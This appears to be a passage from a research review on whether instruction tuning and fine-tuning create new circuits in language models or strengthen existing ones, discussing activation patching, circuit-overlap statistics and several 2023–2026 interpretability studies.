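Mixing two models can also disrupt the computation, because the later layers receive activations that did not occur in training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in a study of carrying digits in arithmetic. It transfers activations between two checkpoints of a model, once from a problem with the opposite carry and once from the same problem. Both transfers mix the checkpoints, so subtracting the second effect from the first isolates the effect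 of the carry.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests whether a change in the late layers works without the changes in the early ones. He cuts the base model and the tuned model at the same depth, and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Let $\Delta_B$ be the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones when the early layers come from the base model, and $\Delta_D$ the same effect when the early layers come from the tuned model. The interaction is

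$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

Across five pairs of base and instruct models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers raised the score of the instruct model's preferred token by 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when they followed the tuned ones. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, would be near zero if the tuned late layers worked equally well with either set of early layers. It was 1.68, so most of the 2.44-logit effect depended on changes earlier in the network. This result is compatible with both reweighting and rewiring, because the tuned early layers might only be strengthening a signal that the base model already used.

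### The chat template

The comparisons above assume that both models receive the same text. But in normal use, only the instruct model receives a chat template. If each model receives its usual input, any difference between their circuits could come from the extra tokens. Position-by-position patching is also harder because the two inputs have different lengths.

Pandere and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both models identical tokens without a template. But the instruct model's usual input includes a template, and some effects of tuning may depend on it. This is plausible because the template's markers lie between the user's text and the answer, so information can pass through them to the output (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

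Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, give more direct evidence from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on narrow behaviours, such as always answering in German. They then copied the stored information that attention heads read from earlier tokens, taking it from the fine-tuned model and putting it into the model as it was before this training. This was enough to transfer several of the behaviours, including answering in German. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the template. Loos and Eberle suggest that training writes the behaviour into these positions because their tokens are the same in every example. Their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments did not test whether the first round of tuning works in the same way.

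One remedy is to run the instruct model both with and without the chat template. The difference between these two runs shows the template's effect, while comparing the run without it to the base model shows the effect of the changed weights on plain text. Running the base model with the template would complete the comparison, but the template's markers may mean little to a model that has never trained on them.

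### Other differences between the two models

The three instruct models that Pandere and colleagues studied are public releases, so the results may reflect later training stages as well as instruction tuning. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, Zhou measured a smaller interaction in the checkpoint saved after instruction tuning than in the final model, so a comparison using only the final model would have overstated the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing Pythia 2.8B with dolly-v2-3b avoids this problem.

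A base model may already have learned from instructions before it is tuned. Ordinary web text contains many questions followed by answers, and some developers add instruction data during pre-training. If the base model's circuit closely matches the instruct model's, this earlier training may be one reason. Outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is when the developer has not published the pre-training data.

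### Noise in the scores

Even two searches of the same model can produce different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruct version. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from each set of prompts and ran a search on each sample. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits from the same model was only 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

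Two circuit searches of a single model might share no more than 0.55 of their edges, so an edge overlap of 0.55 between a base model and its instruct version does not by itself show that tuning changed the circuit. Researchers therefore need upper reference points as well as the chance level. They can get these by measuring the overlap between repeated searches of the base model and between repeated searches of the instruct model. Only an overlap clearly below both upper reference points is evidence that tuning changed the circuit.

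Part of the noise comes from real variation between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, without gradients, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the simpler form of edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. The search settings also affect which circuit is found. When Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to predict a year later than a given one, changing how the search combined scores and replaced activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the first was only 0.09. A comparison of two models therefore needs to use the same settings for both.

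Some of these figures probably overstate how unstable a faithful circuit would be. For the "Mary and John" task, the circuits in the test of settings had only 3 to 12 edges, so replacing one or two of them changes the overlap greatly. These circuits also gave a different prediction from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement with each other is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

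### Overlap and function

A high overlap does not show that the shared components do the same job. A head could be near the top of both lists because it supports the prompt's answer in the base model and the answer from memory in the instruct model. Pandere and colleagues check for this with an index of each head's role:

$$S = \frac{\text{pull towards prompt} - \text{pull towards memory}}{|\text{pull towards prompt}| + |\text{pull towards memory}|}$$

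A head with pulls of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5, while a head that only supports memory has an index of −1. If tuning flips the sign, the head has reversed its role, even though the overlap stays the same.

A stronger test for whole circuits is to take the edges found in one model and measure their faithfulness in the other. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) did this in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The base and instruct circuits shared about 65% of their edges when each contained the top 5% of edges. In Qwen2.5-7B with low anchors, the model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the circuit from its instruct version had only 0.29. With high anchors, circuits often transferred well. The percentage of shared edges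 was similar for low and high anchors, so it could not have predicted which circuits would transfer.

Transfer can also work in one direction only. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for two tasks, naming a word's category and naming a capital city's country. The circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains the difference. A fair comparison should therefore use circuits of equal size and test transfer in both directions.

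Even a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, although circuits found for each task separately failed on the other. A circuit can also combine mechanisms within one task if the model solves some examples differently from others. Tuning might then shift many examples from one mechanism to the other, but a search that averages over all the examples could return nearly the same circuit before and after. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping examples by their edge scores, then finding a separate circuit for each group.

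## How does instruction tuning differ from fine-tuning on a single task?

*Single-task fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of one task, such as arithmetic. Instruction tuning minimises the same loss, but its instructions vary, so the model has to work out the task from each prompt, which single-task fine-tuning doesn't require. Much of the detailed evidence on how fine-tuning changes a circuit comes from single-task training, because researchers can measure one ability before and after.

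### What the two kinds of data reward

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, trained models on sets of 2,000 to 5,000 arithmetic problems. A typical prompt is an instruction to calculate an expression and give only the final answer, followed by "26 * 15 =". Other prompts use the same wording with different numbers. A model that ignored the instruction and evaluated any expression it saw would do as well in this training as a model that relied on the instruction.

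Training on Dolly penalises this kind of shortcut, because some passages come with a request for a summary and others with a question or a request for a list of names. A model that summarised every passage would give many of the correct answers a low probability.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, divide a prompt into a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data. In single-task training, the task identifier is constant. Suppose instead that the same passage appears equally often with eight instructions, each with a different one-token answer. A model that ignores the instruction can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the eight answers, which gives an average loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero. In real instruction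 data, many requests, such as Dolly's question about camels, do not divide neatly into task and data.

During single-task training, a model can ignore the instruction but doesn't have to, and some models have even learned to follow instructions in general from data for one task. It is also hard to predict from the training data how fine-tuning will affect other abilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic raised its accuracy at tracking which object is in which box from 0.66 to 0.82. Training on conversations instead raised it only to 0.67, although one might expect conversations to improve a wider range of abilities than arithmetic does.

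Further training can weaken or strengthen abilities a model already had. Narrow training made the small models of Jain and colleagues fail at a task they had mastered, and Databricks reports that its largest Dolly model also lost some abilities. Yet a version of GPT-2 trained on the Dolly dataset favoured the correct name in the "Mary and John" task more strongly than the original did. These are individual cases with training runs of different lengths, so they do not show which kind of training better preserves abilities that the training data does not cover.

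### A wrapper over an existing ability

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has developed in 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues tested it on artificial tasks, where they could control which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. They generated strings of letters from a formal grammar and trained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs. They then fine-tuned the model only on counting the letter *b*.

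Some versions of the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut: the string always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model that could already count *a* could get the right answer by adding one. If $f$ is the old ability and $d$ the string, the tuned model then computes

$$g(f(d)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a *wrapper*, a small transformation that leaves the ability underneath it intact.

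The model's reliance on the shortcut depended on its pre-training. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pre-training had required counting *b*, the tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and its accuracy at counting *a* fell quickly. When pre-training had covered counting *b* well, the model learned to count *b* properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut.

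Much of the old ability remained despite the lost accuracy. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance at counting *a*, while performance at counting *b* fell. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the residual stream.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the tuned models on the old task to see how quickly the ability came back. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had practiced *b* extensively in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice on *b* took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The 3,000-step recovery was only modestly faster than this, so the speed of recovery is much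 better evidence that the ability stayed intact in the models with more practice on *b*.

The learning rate mattered throughout. The researchers used one tenth and one hundredth of the average pre-training rate, and the old ability was harder to detect with a probe only when they used the higher rate and the model had little earlier practice on *b*. OLMo 2's peak rate in instruction tuning was one thirtieth of its peak pre-training rate, roughly between the two. This makes wrappers plausible in instruction tuning, although the OLMo comparison uses peak rates rather than averages.

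Jain and colleagues also took language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before retraining, two of the six tuned versions put twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a comparison model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% and 44% in the two tuned versions, compared with 31% in the comparison model. The other four versions still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining, so their faster recovery is weaker evidence.

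### The same circuit, made stronger

It is harder to establish whether anything similar happens in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows in advance which abilities it has or how it implements them. In their experiment with objects in boxes, Prakash and colleagues first had to find the circuit. They used LLaMA-7B, which is larger than the small models this report covers. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

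Using path patching, they found 72 attention heads that act in four stages:

1. At the first mention of Box F, five "structure reader" heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the second mention, 20 "position detector" heads use this information to find the position of the correct object.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry the position to the last token.
4. At the last token, 40 "value fetcher" heads use the position to attend to the object and copy its name.

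The circuit tracks where the object is in the text. When the researchers inserted the position heads' outputs from a prompt with different boxes and objects, the model tended to name the object at the position that had been correct in the other prompt.

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B and ablated all the others. The table gives the accuracy on 500 prompts. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

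| Model | Further training | Full model | Base model's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations shared by users | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model. Random sets of the same number of heads had almost zero accuracy. Tuning therefore strengthened the heads that LLaMA-7B already used, but those heads do not account for the full 0.82.

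A separate search in Goat-7B found a larger circuit of 175 heads, which the paper describes as roughly containing the original one. Counted by group, 54 of the original 72 heads reappear in the same role, so a quarter do not. The Jaccard overlap is 54/193, or 0.28, which is below the 0.3 that Pandere and colleagues treat as a sign of rewiring. But the difference in size alone would limit the overlap to 72/175, or 0.41, and that difference arises partly because the researchers kept the 90 highest-ranked heads in LLaMA-7B and 200 in Goat-7B before removing redundant ones.

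Running Goat-7B's circuit in LLaMA-7B gives better evidence that the extra heads could already help with the task before tuning. With only the circuit's 175 heads active, the base model's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, more than two thirds of the way to the tuned model's 0.82. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads work against the correct answer, and that the base model does better without them.

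They also used cross-model patching to look for the source of the improvement. Inserting the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to that of the tuned model. Inserting the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. The value fetcher result shows that the base model can use the tuned signal. It doesn't show that training improved the value fetchers themselves, because they are the last stage of the circuit and their outputs include any improvement in the earlier stages.

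### Strengthening, reversing and restoring the GPT-2 small circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested the idea on the well-studied circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" over "John". They fine-tuned the model on 6,360 sentences requiring this kind of choice. The average logit difference rose from 3.55 to 6.32 after one pass through the data, 11.56 after three passes, and 26.83 after 100.

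The original heads did most of this work. After three passes, newly recruited heads accounted for 2.2 of the tuned circuit's 11.50 logits. After 100 passes, they accounted for only 0.41 of 26.65. Chhabra and colleagues identify three changes that strengthened the circuit:

- Existing heads did their old job more strongly. One name mover, for example, attended less to the repeated name.
- Additional heads took on roles that other heads in the circuit already had.
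- Some backup name movers began to act as ordinary name movers. The direct contribution of one such head rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits.

Even the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, became stronger. This would be unexpected if training strengthened only helpful components.

GPT-2 small already favoured the correct name nearly every time, so its accuracy could barely improve. Training can still lower the loss by strengthening the same mechanism to give the correct name a higher probability. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens to a circuit that already works, but it provides little evidence about how a model learns something it cannot do.

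Training can also make the same heads do something different. Chhabra and colleagues changed the last word of each sentence to the repeated name, so the model learned to write sentences like "John gave the drink to John". After five passes, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers lowered the repeated name's score instead of the other name's. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from "John", hardly mattered.

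In another version, the last word was a random name from outside the sentence. Name movers lost their ability to copy the correct name, and S-inhibition heads steered attention away from both names in the sentence. A third version replaced the second "John" with a random name and had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

These reversals fit awkwardly into the distinction between reweighting and rewiring, because many of the same heads now help to produce the opposite answer.

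The researchers then retrained the damaged models on the correct sentences. As expected, performance recovered. The heads also returned to their original roles, often with a stronger effect than before. This second result is more informative, because retraining could in principle have produced a different circuit but instead produced one similar to the original.

The pattern was similar for a second task, in which the model completes a year range with a later year. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the strength of one head's signal for the starting year, from 17.31 to 36.72. Training on ranges that ran backwards reversed the preference in the feed-forward layers and removed most of the attention heads from the circuit, but retraining on correct ranges restored them.

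### Tasks the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues objected that earlier studies had used tasks the base model could already do, or had trained on general data. They instead chose arithmetic tasks with much more room for improvement. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems for Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, before and after training all its weights.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
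| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% |

At several checkpoints during training, they scored the model's edges with integrated gradients and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then counted how many components and edges had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint. If a circuit starts with 100 edges, and 30, 20 and 10 edges change in three successive intervals, the average rate of change is 20% per interval.

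On this measure, edges changed two to three times as fast as components. Changes became less frequent as accuracy improved, which suggests that the circuit was stabilizing. The researchers found the same general pattern whether they used LoRA or trained all the weights, and also in GPT-Neo 2.7B and the larger OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

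The comparison between components and edges is weaker evidence than it seems. A head with 40 edges in the circuit can lose 39 of them and still count as unchanged, so components are bound to look more stable than edges. The metric also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and later returns, so it does not measure the net difference between the first circuit and the last.

The same contrast appears even without fine-tuning between the two searches. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes pairs of circuits for the same task in the same model. Across six tasks, the two circuits shared 49% to 67% of their components but only 4% to 6% of their edges. These figures show how much two circuits for one task can differ, but ordinary searches may find circuits that overlap more.

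Stable components may not be specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within one model. In Google's Gemma 2 models, with components ranked by integrated gradients, the Jaccard overlap between the circuits for any two tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and the "Mary and John" task were identical.

Edges also vary with small changes to the task. When Rai and colleagues searched for circuits on different variants of one task in the same model, the top 5% of edges had an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66. Wang, Hu and colleagues checked how their circuits responded to changes in the problems and found them more stable than those of a randomly initialised model. But they did not subtract the variation caused by changing the problems from the change they attribute to training.

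A different experiment gives them better support. In a new LoRA run, they gave more trainable weights to the five layers where the edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. The edge changes therefore helped identify where training could improve the model, although finding these layers required a completed tuning run.

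Evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits has also led to new training methods. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) cites this evidence as a reason to update only the components responsible for correct mathematical reasoning.

### Does strengthening require an ability that is already there?

The results fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens circuits that already work and reorganises those that don't. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small was almost perfect on its task, and it kept its circuit. LLaMA-7B was right about two thirds of the time, and its circuit grew but kept its function. Pythia-1.4B did badly on most of the arithmetic tasks, and many of its edges changed. In the letter-counting experiments, too, a model with little practice counting *b* learned to do so properly only at the higher learning rate, and only if the shortcut sometimes failed.

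Part of the apparent disagreement could also come from the choice of method. Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues traced attention heads and tested what they did, while Wang, Hu and colleagues counted edges above a cut-off. All three studies found that many of the same components remained.

A model with low accuracy on a task may still have some ability to do it. Pythia-1.4B solved 46.9% of the problems with numbers up to 100 before tuning, so it must have had some usable arithmetic. It could have had a weak addition circuit that training strengthened while many minor edges changed around it. Researchers could test this by running the base model's circuit in the tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead found and tested a new circuit at each checkpoint. Their addition and subtraction tasks would suit the test well, because the operations stay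 the same while the starting accuracy ranges from 46.9% down to 9.9%. If strengthening depends on prior ability, the base circuit should account for less of the tuned model's performance on tasks with lower starting accuracy.

Fine-tuning can change a circuit's edges even when the base model already has the behaviour. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) examines circuits for "us versus them" bias, the tendency to describe one's own group more favourably than others. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 88% to 92% of the 300 most important edges. GPT-2 Large kept only 10% in the circuit for other groups, and a Llama 2 model kept 2% in the circuit for one's own group. The cut-off may explain part of this difference, because 300 edges are a much smaller share of a large model's connections. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from GPT-2 small,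 the source of much of the evidence for stable circuits.

In the same study, fine-tuning to reduce the bias left 98% of the top edges in GPT-2 small unchanged. As with the reversed name circuit, behaviour can change while the list of important connections stays almost the same. Prior ability probably affects how much a circuit changes, but the evidence does not yet separate its effect from those of model size and measurement.

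### Which findings carry over to instruction tuning?

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Chhabra and colleagues examined the name circuit in publicly available versions of GPT-2. The logit difference was 3.55 in the original model and 5.39 in the version tuned on Dolly, where the circuit they found reproduced 98% of the tuned model's logit difference. Dolly has no category for completing sentences about two people, so the gain is a side effect, and it is about two thirds as large as the gain from one pass through sentences made for the task.

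More training alone does not explain the increase, since a version trained on Wikipedia text had a logit difference of 3.46. However, a version trained on mathematical text reached 4.5, so the effect is not specific to instructions. Different people trained these models, probably with different settings and for different lengths of time. Tuning on Dolly might also have made the model more confident in general, which would increase the logit difference between the two names without changing the circuit specifically. Measuring the logit difference on several unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

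Vicuna-7B, the model trained on conversations, is the other close match. LLaMA-7B's circuit reproduced 97% of Vicuna's accuracy on the box task, so training on conversations left the circuit largely intact. But that training raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so there is almost no improvement to explain. The evidence for a stronger box circuit comes entirely from the two arithmetic models.

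Comparisons of base and instruct models also find that components are more stable than edges. In the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that Pandere and colleagues studied, the top 10 heads overlapped by more than 0.6 in every pair, while the top 50 edges overlapped by 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. These results are open to the same doubts as the arithmetic results. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Owusu and colleagues found that base and instruct versions shared about 65% of their top edges, close to the 66% to 71% shared by the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model. Tuning therefore changed the set of important edges only slightly more than changing the number in the prompt did.

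The finding about wrappers suggests a test for abilities that seem to disappear in instruction tuning, such as letter writing in dolly-v2-12b. Researchers could train the tuned model on letters and compare how many steps it needs to regain the ability with how many a model that never had it needs to learn it. A quicker recovery would suggest that tuning had only covered the ability up. Safety measures may also only cover up the behaviour that developers want to remove, and Jain and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could undo such a wrapper.

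The reversed name circuit is less relevant to the errors in Dolly. All 6,360 altered sentences taught the model the same wrong rule, so every example pushed the name movers in the same direction. Dolly's wrong answers about capitals, birth dates and animals share no rule, so they are unlikely to reverse a circuit this way.

Single-task experiments are least informative about how a model chooses between tasks. Even in the letter-counting models, where special tokens identified the task during pre-training, fine-tuning used only one task. A model can learn to add, or to pick the right name, without changing the mechanism that determines when to do so. In training on mixed instructions, a change to that mechanism can lower the loss even if the circuits for the individual tasks do not change.

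## Does instruction tuning build new circuits or reweight old ones?

Most of the direct evidence favours reweighting, at least for attention heads. In the behaviours researchers have compared before and after tuning, most of the important heads in the instruct model were already important in the base model. The evidence on connections between components is less clear.

Pandere and colleagues ran the closest test in small models, comparing Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B with their instruct versions. The test involves a choice between using information from the prompt and using the model's memory, so it is more relevant to how a model decides what to do than arithmetic or name completion is.

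### Believing the prompt or the memory

Pandere and colleagues measured behaviour on prompts such as the one about Lionel Messi and basketball by letting each model write up to ten tokens and checking whether the text contained the false answer, the true one or neither.

They presented each false fact in two forms. The terse form is one sentence followed by an unfinished repetition of it. The coherent form is a short passage that supports the false fact with invented details. One passage claims that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, that a government website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

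| Model | Terse, base | Terse, instruct | Coherent, base | Coherent, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Under the terse form, all three instruct models went along with the prompt much less often than their base versions, although training a model to follow instructions might be expected to have the opposite effect. Pandere and colleagues consider this sensible, since the prompt's statement is false and has no support. Most of the answers that no longer matched the statement gave the true fact instead, though Gemma's instruct version gave neither answer on 48 of its 870 prompts, which its base version never did.

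The coherent passage almost removed the difference in Llama and Gemma, and reduced it to 12 percentage points in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept a bare contradiction, but that they can still be misled by a well-written falsehood. But the passage also repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question and the word "Answer", a format common in instruct models' training. Either feature might lead the models to accept the false answer even without supporting detail.

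### The rule and the verdict

Pandere and colleagues decided in advance how to classify their results, setting the thresholds for high and low overlap at 0.6 and 0.3. They call reweighting *gating*.

| Head overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No change to explain |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating, with rewired edges |
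| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

The main classification depends on the heads, and the edges determine only the type of gating. A model that kept all its important heads but connected them completely differently would still count as gated. This choice of definition matters because in the arithmetic study of Pythia-1.4B, a similar pattern of stable components and changing edges counted as a new circuit.

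| Model | Head overlap | Overlap of top 50 edges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.61 | Strict gating |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.39 | Gating, edges ambiguous |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.54 | Gating, edges ambiguous |

No model comes near the threshold for rewiring, but two of the labels would change if the model's two versions shared one fewer head or edge. The head overlap is an average over two top-10 lists, one for heads that favour the prompt and one for heads that favour memory. Qwen's two versions share eight heads in the first list (0.67) and seven in the second (0.54). With one fewer shared head in either list, the average would fall to about 0.55 and Qwen would get no label. Llama's two versions share 38 of their top 50 edges. With 37, the overlap would be 0.59 and Llama would no longer count as strict gating.

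In all three models, the edge overlap depends on how many top edges are compared. It is 0.67 for the top 10, which would classify each model as strictly gated, but only 0.35 to 0.47 for the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues compare their overlaps with chance but not with the overlap between repeated searches of the same model, so Qwen's 0.39 could reflect a real change in its connections or an unstable search.

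Other measurements give stronger evidence than Qwen's 0.60 that it kept many of its most important heads. When Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads on the coherent passages, Qwen's base and instruct versions had the same top 10. On the terse prompts, the two versions shared nine of the top 10, but the overlap fell to 0.54 for the top 20. The doubt is therefore mainly about lower-ranked heads.

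Another limitation is that most of the prompts for all three models are about athletes and their sports (70% for Llama and Qwen, 61% for Gemma). World capitals account for only 20 of Llama's 764 prompts. The researchers needed single-token answers, which ruled out the names of authors and company founders. If tuning had changed the heads that handle capitals or languages but not those that handle sports, a ranking over all the prompts could easily hide the change.

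### Removing the heads that favour the prompt

The ablations are better evidence than the overlaps because they test what the heads do. The table shows the effect of removing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer. Its fourth column gives the drop as a share of the model's starting rate.

| Model | Followed the false statement | Drop after ablation | Share removed | Average change with random heads |
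|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5% | 31 points | 46% | 0 points |
| Llama, instruct | 26.3% | 10 points | 38% | −1 point |
| Qwen, base | 64.5% | 41 points | 64% | −3 points |
| Qwen, instruct | 22.0% | 12 points | 55% | +2 points |
| Gemma, base | 87.0% | 83 points | 95% | 0 points |
| Gemma, instruct | 36.9% | 34 points | 92% | 0 points |

Within each family, a few heads account for nearly the same share of the behaviour before and after tuning, as we would expect from reweighting. In all six models, ablating these heads had a larger effect than ablating any of the ten random sets of heads. In Llama, however, more than half of the behaviour remained after the ablation, and the components responsible for that portion could have changed without affecting this test.

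As predicted, ablating the five heads that most favour memory had the opposite effect, but a smaller one, raising the rate of following the false statement by 4 to 25 points. In Llama, ablating some random sets of heads raised the rate at least as much. Pandere and colleagues also amplified the heads and, separately, set their outputs to zero. The result went in the predicted direction in all 36 combinations of model and intervention. These combinations reuse the same few heads, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 independent tests.

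### What did tuning change?

If the heads stayed the same and the behaviour changed by 41 to 50 points, something must have become stronger or weaker. Pandere and colleagues looked for this change in their index of each head's role, which runs from −1 (the head supports only memory) to 1 (it supports only the prompt). Only two or three heads per family switched between mainly supporting memory and mainly supporting the prompt, and the average index moved by less than 0.05.

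Such a small change in the index explains little of the change in behaviour, but the index is also a poor measure of strength, because a head with pulls of 3 and 1 has the same index as one with pulls of 6 and 2. The study gives good evidence of which heads tuning preserved, but much less evidence of how it changed them. The heads might add more or less to the residual stream, or they might receive a stronger memory of the true fact from earlier layers. Cross-model patching of both the heads and the earlier layers could help distinguish these possibilities, but Pandere and colleagues leave it to future work.

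*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It studies a related behaviour, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly until the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example with "I think the answer is B". Most of the models studied have 7 billion parameters or more, but the paper also covers the small model Gemma 2 2B. In the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, Gupta, Zhang and Jin replaced the outputs of seven attention heads with those from the same prompt without the hint. This restored the correct answer in 80% of the cases they had not used to find the heads.

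They then checked whether tuning had produced the behaviour by changing the heads' own weights. They copied the weights that determine what a head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream from the base model into six heads of the instruct model. If tuning had built the behaviour there, the copy should have removed it. On a set of prompts where Gemma 2 2B had always chosen the hinted option, it still did so at least 95% of the time. In a Tülu 3 8B checkpoint saved immediately after instruction tuning, the rate stayed at about 80%.

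When Gupta and colleagues copied the first twelve layers of the tuned Tülu checkpoint into its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of choosing the hinted option rose from 21% to 90%. Copying only the feed-forward weights of the first two layers raised it to 57%. Early layers can therefore switch on the behaviour by sending different information to the later heads. This still counts as reweighting, because the same heads produce the behaviour at a different strength, but a researcher who looked only at changes in those heads' weights would not find the cause.

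### Two hundred unrelated examples

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves, for only 50 steps on 200 general instructions and answers, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the base model had chosen the hinted option on about a fifth of the test prompts. After this training, it did so on 86% to 94%, depending on which 200 examples they used. The Tülu checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%.

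The researchers had already identified eight important heads in Meta's own instruct version of the same base model. Patching these heads in the newly tuned models undid 54% to 73% of the switches to the hinted option, while patching random sets of eight undid at most 3%. The researchers had also used some of the test questions to select the heads, so the figures may be slightly too high. Even so, 50 training steps on unrelated examples would be unlikely to build a circuit from the same heads as Meta's much longer training unless the base model already had most of it.

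Gupta and colleagues got part of the effect without training by placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question, which raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. Patching six of the heads undid about half of the switches the dialogue had caused. No weights had changed, so the base model must already have been able to use these heads in this way.

The evidence for small models is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the added dialogue caused a switch on only 7 of 42 comparable prompts. Training on 200 examples made the model choose the hinted option 94% of the time, but it answered only 29% of the same questions correctly without a hint. Some of its wrong answers may therefore occur because the model is easily confused, not because a circuit has become newly active.

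The same study shows that the chat template can make tuning appear to create a behaviour the base model already has. On questions that both versions of Gemma 2 2B answered correctly without a hint, adding a hint in plain text made the base model switch its answer 70% of the time and the instruct model 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. In chat format, the instruct model also switched 62% of the time, but the base model never did, because it failed to answer most questions in a format it did not know.

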